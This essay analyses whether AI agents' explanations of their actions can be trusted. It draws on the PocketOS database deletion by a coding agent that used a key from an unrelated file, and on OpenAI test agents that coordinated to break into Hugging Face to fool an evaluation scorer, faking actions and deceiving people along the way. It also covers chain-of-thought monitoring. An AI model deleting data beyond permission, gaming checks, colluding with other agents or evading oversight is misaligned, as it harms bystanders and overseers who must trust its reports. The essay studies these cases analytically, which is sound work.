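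In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the command came with a valid token, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. But the command contains no reasons, so he presumably got this from Crane.

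Tom's Hardware's reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) was published. Live Science was still waiting for a comment from Anthropic when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Some backups had survived too. Railway keeps a separate set offsite in case of disaster, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Some accounts missed this. A week later, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still described PocketOS as having recovered from the three-month-old backup, though the same article quotes Railway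 as having restored the data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions significant data loss but not the recovery.

### Reading the confession

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The reply is written like a confession, and Crane calls it one. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and said it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action nobody asked for.

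The reply mixes several sorts of claim, and Crane didn't need the agent's help to check most of them.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | His own messages |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | The log of what it did |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them | The text of the rules |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment | Reasoning it wrote before the deletion, or a rerun |

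The agent's claim that it guessed is the only one that explains why it went ahead, and the hardest to check. If the agent had written before the deletion that this was surely just a staging volume, that would be decent evidence. Otherwise someone would have to run the kind of test that Karvonen and colleagues' system ran with prompts. They could rebuild the situation around a dummy database, label the volume as live in half of the runs, and compare how often the agent deleted it with and without the label. If the guess was the real cause, the label should make deletions much rarer. This could take many runs, since an agent that does something like this once in a thousand sessions would rarely do it in a test.

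Read literally, the rule that the agent quoted didn't cover the deletion. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's code, and the examples in the rule are git commands that can discard work or overwrite the shared history. The agent deleted the volume by sending a command to Railway, which didn't involve git. A sensible employee would realise that a rule against overwriting code applies even more strongly to wiping a customer database, and the agent made this argument in its reply. So the model could extend the rule correctly when Crane asked about it afterwards. Similarly, GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme when asked, just after it had used them as a rhyme.

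The other rule in the reply is never to guess, written in capitals with a swear word. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats this as an instruction the agent had received. Crane writes that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's published rules and with his own project's. But he doesn't quote his question to the agent, and if the line came from that question, it wasn't a rule when the agent deleted the volume.

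The agent's reply is both too harsh and incomplete as an account of what went wrong. Two of the four failings it lists, not understanding the command and not reading the documentation, don't violate any rule it quotes. The published text omits that the agent had taken a key from an unrelated file, which many people would consider the worst thing it did. It also omits the unrestricted token and the lack of any confirmation step, although Crane thinks Railway's failings were arguably worse than Cursor's. The Gizmodo article questions whether a chatbot can be expected to apportion fault accurately after such a mistake, and its writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. Chatbots often tell people what they seem to want to hear, and Crane, who had just lost his customers' bookings, probably didn't want to hear that his unrestricted token was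 partly to blame.

The confession has some value as evidence. It quotes a rule that Crane recognises, so the rule was almost certainly in the text the model was working from. That makes it unlikely that the agent deleted the volume because nobody had told it to be careful. Crane sensibly concluded that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems it can reach have to enforce the limits.

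But the fact that a rule was in the model's input doesn't show that the rule influenced the decision. The model wrote its reply after the event, from a transcript that now included the deletion and Crane's question. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, the reply could be a reconstruction of what usually goes wrong in such cases. Crane, or a different model given the same transcript and told to answer as the agent, could probably have written something very similar.

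An earlier case shows that an agent's statements can be unreliable even when it is admitting fault. In July 2025 Fortune reported that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent admitted that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when some queries came back empty. Nobody could easily check whether anything like panic had occurred inside the model, but Lemkin could check the agent's claim that rolling back the database wouldn't restore the data. He tried it and got the data back. Lemkin said afterwards that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

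### The next session

The agent could still repeat the mistakes it listed so clearly, because a conversation doesn't change a model's weights and a new session normally starts without the transcript of the old one. Crane would have more reason to hope that a new employee who gave the same list wouldn't repeat them. He could add the lesson to the project's rules, where the next session would read it, but the rules already there hadn't prevented the deletion.

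People responded to these incidents mostly by changing the systems around the agents. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that come as direct commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating test databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. Chandler describes a similar accident in March 2026, when Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code agent deleted the live database of his teaching platform. Grigorev added backups, daily tests of whether he could restore them, and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent itself. All these measures work equally well whether or not the agent's explanation was true.

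They also don't help anyone who hasn't adopted them. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that another Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### People invent reasons too

Abdelwahab contrasts agents with people, and writes that a human running a command knows why they are running it. But psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about why they do things. If we accept people's explanations anyway, it may seem unfair to dismiss the agent's.

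*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, people talked about things like the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned the position. Virtually everyone denied that position could have made a difference when asked about it directly. Qwen3-8B did much the same when it chose the first television show on a list and wrote that the show had been a big hit.

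The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair may really have seemed a little better made. If so, they reported their impression correctly but didn't know what had caused it.

It's harder to say this about a later experiment. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. For three of each person's 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, or no more than about a quarter if we include those who claimed afterwards to have noticed something.

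Participants who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made, and on the whole their explanations were as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. One participant mentioned liking earrings. The woman in the photograph was wearing them, but the woman the participant had actually chosen was not.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often base such explanations on common beliefs about what causes what, without observing their own thinking. In one of their examples, people read a job applicant's file, judged her, and said how much various details had affected their judgement. Other people, who only heard about the details, guessed how much each would matter. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were mostly wrong about what had affected how much people liked her, but right about what had affected how intelligent she seemed, because the common belief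 that good grades make someone seem intelligent is correct.

This is uncomfortably close to Mayne and colleagues' finding that an outsider's explanation of a model was nearly as useful as the model's own. It also means we can't distinguish people from models just by saying that people know their own reasons.

### Why a colleague's explanation is still worth having

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway user reported a similar mistake in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The user wrote that they had deleted the wrong volume, which contained their live data, and a Railway employee replied that this command deletes immediately and permanently.

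Suppose a PocketOS employee had done this and told Crane that she had mixed up two volumes. Her account might be wrong in the way the shoppers' accounts were. Perhaps she was tired, or chose that volume because it was last on the list. Crane could still use her account to predict her behavior fairly well, for reasons that don't depend on her having observed her own thinking accurately.

He has a mind much like hers. He knows how easy it is to confuse two long strings of letters and digits, and that someone who mixes them up is unlikely to start deleting databases on purpose. He fills the gaps in her explanation with his own experience, and what he concludes is usually about right.

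She will also remember that Saturday, which will probably make her check the volume twice for years, whatever caused the slip. Memory helps her explain the slip too, because she may recall looking at the list or being interrupted by a phone call. Such memories are fallible, as the photographs show, but they give her evidence beyond the written record.

Giving a reason also commits her. If she says that she thought it was the staging volume, she implies that she wouldn't have deleted a live one, and Crane can hold her to that. If she knowingly deletes a live volume a month later, he will conclude that she lied or that her word is worthless, and she may lose her job. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that when people describe their own minds, they are largely making commitments like this one, and that they make themselves predictable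 by living up to what they have said. An explanation can therefore be a good guide to what someone will do even if it is wrong about why they acted.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014) provides some experimental support for this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again after the card trick. People who had received the wrong photograph without noticing became more likely to choose that face the second time. Believing they had chosen it may have changed their preference more than any reason they gave, but either way a false account of the past affected what they did next.

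### Which of these does a deployed model have?

A model learns from human writing and shares some of our psychology, or at least imitates it well, so people often guess correctly what it will do. But the resemblance fails in places that are hard to foresee. Most people would expect anyone who understood the word "staging" to hesitate before using a key from an unrelated file to delete something. Abdelwahab thinks agents often don't grasp the difference between staging and live systems, or have a wrong idea of it, and so don't register what a command will destroy.

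Within a session, the agent can reread every command it has issued, word for word, which no employee could do. But the transcript leaves out anything the model computed and didn't write down, and the agent may remember nothing once the session ends. Some tools save notes from one session to the next, but a note such as "never delete a volume without asking" is only more text for the model to read, and Crane's agent had already read text like that before the deletion.

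The largest difference is in commitment. Within a conversation, a model's earlier statements are part of its input, so they can influence what it does later. If Crane had continued the session, the confession might well have made the agent more careful. Beyond that session, "I should have asked you first" doesn't commit the agent to anything. The agent has no job to lose, and a copy of the model working for another company won't have the confession in its input.

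Hase and Potts, and Guo and colleagues, have had partial success in training models to describe their own behaviour accurately. If that worked reliably for agents, an agent's statement about what it would do next time could be worth as much as an employee's, and perhaps more, since employees don't always act consistently. For now, only the companies can make commitments after an accident like this. When Railway announces that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, its customers can test the claim, and complain or switch providers if it isn't true.

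### Is it a double standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics often demand too much of algorithms. They suspect this is because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. When a judge explains a sentence, she gives reasons based on what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. We normally accept those reasons without asking what her neurons were doing, which no one could tell us anyway. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same sort of explanation should generally be enough for automated decisions.

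Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which an algorithm should be more transparent than a person. In automated transport, for example, people may need to know how the system works, not just its apparent reasons.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be silly to reject the PocketOS confession merely because it doesn't describe the model's internal computation. No human confession describes what the brain computed either. They could also point out that a judge's written reasons are useful even if something else influenced her, because a higher court can check them against the law and the evidence. Crane could similarly check what the agent said about his instructions and the documentation.

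But the agent's reply is just the sort of explanation they recommend. It states a goal, fixing the credentials, and a belief, that the deletion would affect only staging. If an employee gave this explanation, it might be enough to decide whether she should keep her access to the live database, because she would remember it and could be held to it. This is much less true of the agent, so it is reasonable to ask for something more. We would also be foolish to rely on an employee's explanations if she forgot every conversation overnight and could never be held to anything she had said.

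Scale is another reason to ask for more. A careless employee endangers one company, but thousands of companies use the same model, and a bad habit in it could show up at any of them.

A higher standard is also easier to meet for an agent than for a person. A developer can put an agent through the same task a hundred times, with no memory of earlier runs and the details varied, at least when a dummy database is a good enough copy of the real one. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't erase a shopper's memory and have her choose again from the same stockings in a different order. Some agents have broken out of their permitted limits in tests, so these trials need to be securely isolated.

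Limits on access make sense for people as well as agents. An account-wide token in a forgotten file is dangerous whether a person or an agent finds it, and a 48-hour delay on deletions would have helped the user who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April as much as it would have helped Crane.

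## The Hugging Face break-in: understandable reasons for unacceptable acts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the PocketOS agent, which explained itself only after the deletion, these agents wrote out chains of thought as they worked, so investigators could read the reasons the agents had written down before acting.

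According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

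On 8 July, agents that should have been working alone began leaving messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack began joined in, so we shouldn't assume that the other 500 refused. The attacking agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

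### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag properly. They hoped to find something in Hugging Face's systems that would help them fool the scorer.

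The agents attacked a company to get round a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They could have submitted their flags and passed. Their mistake doesn't make the explanation any less faithful, because a false belief can still be the real reason for an action.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
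|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared resources or login credentials | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR's team didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

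This differs from what Fortune (2026) reported in July. Its article said that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, under a heading which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Looking for answers was part of it, but METR found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond what anyone had authorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

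METR's account also has weaknesses. The team had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the attackers, for most of the reading. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been clearly deceptive. METR can't rule out that Sol lied. The agents' own sentences are therefore stronger evidence than METR's counts.

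Even those sentences come from agents that were willing to falsify records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, though the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. But the agents showed little interest in faking their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read them. That is a reason to take what they wrote there fairly seriously.

### Understanding an act without accepting it

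One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning is easy to understand. A student who can't answer the exam questions might think the same way if their friends were already breaking into the examiner's office. Nobody would accept that as a defence for the burglary, even though it explains why the student joined in.

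Philosophers call the reasons for which someone acted motivating reasons, and the reasons that really count in favour of the act normative reasons. A faithful explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons. For the decision to conform to human values, the agent must have counted the right things as reasons, weighed them sensibly, and stopped where it should have.

This agent treated its peers' behaviour as a reason to join them. People do that too, though most of them know it is a poor excuse. Other agents had a better motive: they gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. One of them concluded, "Sacrifice rational." We would admire this in a rescue team, but here it helped hundreds of agents look for a way to cheat.

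The weight an agent gives each consideration matters because two agents can recognise the same considerations and do opposite things. The agent that mentioned its peers noticed that it was exceeding its task and carried on. METR describes another agent that recognised the activity at Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Someone who knew only that both agents had thought about the limits of their task couldn't have predicted which one would join.

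One agent realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. METR searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did, and one reason they gave was that reporting wasn't their task.

An explanation can still affect how we judge an act, because it may contain an excuse. The agents may have sincerely taken Hugging Face for part of the test, but unclear instructions are a weak excuse because OpenAI had already told them that only the specified flaw would count. A better excuse is that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with each other in some settings, as one researcher told METR, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had also given many of them tasks that nobody could complete. These facts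 shift some of the responsibility to the company, but they don't make the break-in acceptable to Hugging Face, which had agreed to none of it. OpenAI doesn't defend the agents' conduct either. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

People hadn't predicted the attack either, and like AlphaGo's move 37, it makes sense mostly in hindsight. One of the investigators titled a personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. There had been warning signs. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anyone who knew about the notes could have predicted more of them, but it would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company to learn about a scorer.

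### The rule against tricking people

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents refrained from "social engineering" humans, which means manipulating people to gain access to something, but crossed other lines that their training should have taught them to respect.

In one case METR describes, an agent found that it could send emails from a system the agents had broken into, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering, so it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email, and the agent didn't send it.

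The message recording the decision names the vetoing agent as 38148C. METR elsewhere credits an agent called 38148c with discovering how to get into Hugging Face. If they are the same agent, it made the attack possible and later objected to a polite email. METR says only that the vetoing agent probably took part in the attack.

The reason for the veto is also strange. In METR's paraphrase, the agent objected that the email would be social engineering outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agents were supposed to stay. But everything the agents did to Hugging Face was outside the sandbox. Someone who took the objection at face value would have predicted that the agent would leave Hugging Face alone. GPT-5.2's argument against swerving had the same fault, since it applied equally well to the case where GPT-5.2 did swerve.

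Pachocki also makes the limit sound firmer than it was. METR found that one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a description that made it look like a routine test. Another used a stolen account to request access to a dataset, choosing one that looked well established to make the request more likely to succeed. METR calls its evidence of attempts to evade human detection rare and fairly weak, but these small deceptions might have fooled people. The agents also pressured each other. One argued that the information "saves hundreds" and urged another agent to give up its own chance of passing.

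So the agents seem to have avoided one recognisable kind of manipulation, contacting a stranger under false pretences, but not manipulation in general. Perhaps their training had included many examples of deceptive emails but few in which an agent with an impossible task was tempted to attack a bystander. The rule against attacking bystanders was also harder to apply in a hacking test. Breaking into computers was the agents' job, so they had to keep track of whose computers they were allowed to attack, but they could apply a rule against tricking people as usual.

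Or the agents may have followed the rule because they gave up little by doing so. The owner of the dataset might never have answered, and the agents had other ways of getting data. To find out how strong the limit was, someone would have to test agents in a situation where tricking a person was the only way to succeed. Their restraint in one easy case is very weak evidence of what they would do then.

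Pachocki blames the way such rules are taught. A grader, usually another AI model, judges whether a model's actions fit written principles, and developers reward the actions that do. He thinks this works very well on average but can be brittle, because it depends on which situations came up in training and on how the model extends what it learned to new ones. The incident illustrates this well, although nobody has published the training examples that would show where the training fell short.

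Pachocki distinguishes two things developers might want from training. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set. Value alignment means that it holds general principles and can extend them to act reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. An agent with good goal alignment would have understood that OpenAI wanted to measure its skill, and would have reported that its task was impossible. An agent with good value alignment would have left Hugging Face alone even if nobody had told it which targets were allowed. The attackers fell short on both. Pachocki accepts that the distinction can be unclear, since understanding a goal properly often requires understanding the values behind it.

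### Will the reasons stay readable?

METR could investigate motives only because the agents wrote so much down. OpenAI has tried to protect this evidence by rewarding models for their results without rewarding or penalising their reasoning. A model then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look better than it is.

Pachocki warns that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to combine chains of thought with tools that read a model's internal activity. But if these trends continue, investigators of a similar attack in a few years may have a less informative record than METR had.

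### An alien mind or a familiar character?

Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence comes from a very different process than human intelligence does, we can't assume that it follows human principles or extends them as a person would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) are more hopeful about understanding AI in human terms. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by or about people, and in doing so learns to simulate many characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the best way to predict what an AI assistant will do is usually to ask what sort of character it is.

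Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if the model inferred that the Assistant is the sort of character who would sabotage someone's software than if training only changed a narrow habit. The broader change didn't occur when the requests in training explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

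They predict that when AI behaves dangerously, it will have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Behaviour unlike that of any real person or fictional character would be evidence against their theory. However, they attribute some odd behaviour, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but the theory is hard to refute if people can explain away any bizarre act in the same way.

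If Pachocki is right, where an AI's limits lie will depend on its training and may make little sense to us. He also doubts that a good character would survive enough training on very hard objectives, because the model can learn to adapt good-sounding thoughts to suit the objective. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes a more extreme worry, that training leaves AI systems with a mix of inhuman drives that happened to earn rewards and could be catastrophic in unfamiliar situations.

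The two positions are closer than they sound. Pierucci and colleagues read Pachocki as calling AI alien mainly because of its origin and uneven abilities. An AI could be alien in that sense and still have motives people can describe. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI uses concepts humans lack. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything, or whether the underlying model might have goals of its own and only be playing the Assistant.

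Much of the incident fits the idea of a familiar character. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board. Agents conformed, made sacrifices for the group and pressed others to keep their promises. Their patchy ethics are recognisable too, since many human burglars would never hurt anyone. The motives that METR found are familiar to anyone who has marked exams, though they are not much like ambition or resentment.

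Other details fit Pachocki's view better. The agent that objected to an email for being outside the sandbox doesn't seem to have applied its reason the way a person normally would. It is also hard to imagine 700 people joining a burglary without one of them telling the authorities. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so their decisions were not independent, and if they shared a character that would keep quiet, probably none of them would report it.

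Part of what happened may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI says the research model was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board. Looking for other agents may have been a habit that had worked before, and the model would have described it in human terms because it learned to write from humans. Both views predict reasoning that sounds human, so we can't use it to decide between them. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, or just as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour.

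A better test would be to have people predict, from a description of the Assistant's character, how agents would behave in several variations of the incident, and then run those variations in a secure copy of the environment. The other agents might refuse to take part in one variation, and the agent might have to deceive a person to pass in another. Accurate predictions would support Marks and colleagues. If the agents' limits instead followed the examples they had seen in training, that would support Pachocki. The obvious model to test is the one behind most of the attack, but OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run it.
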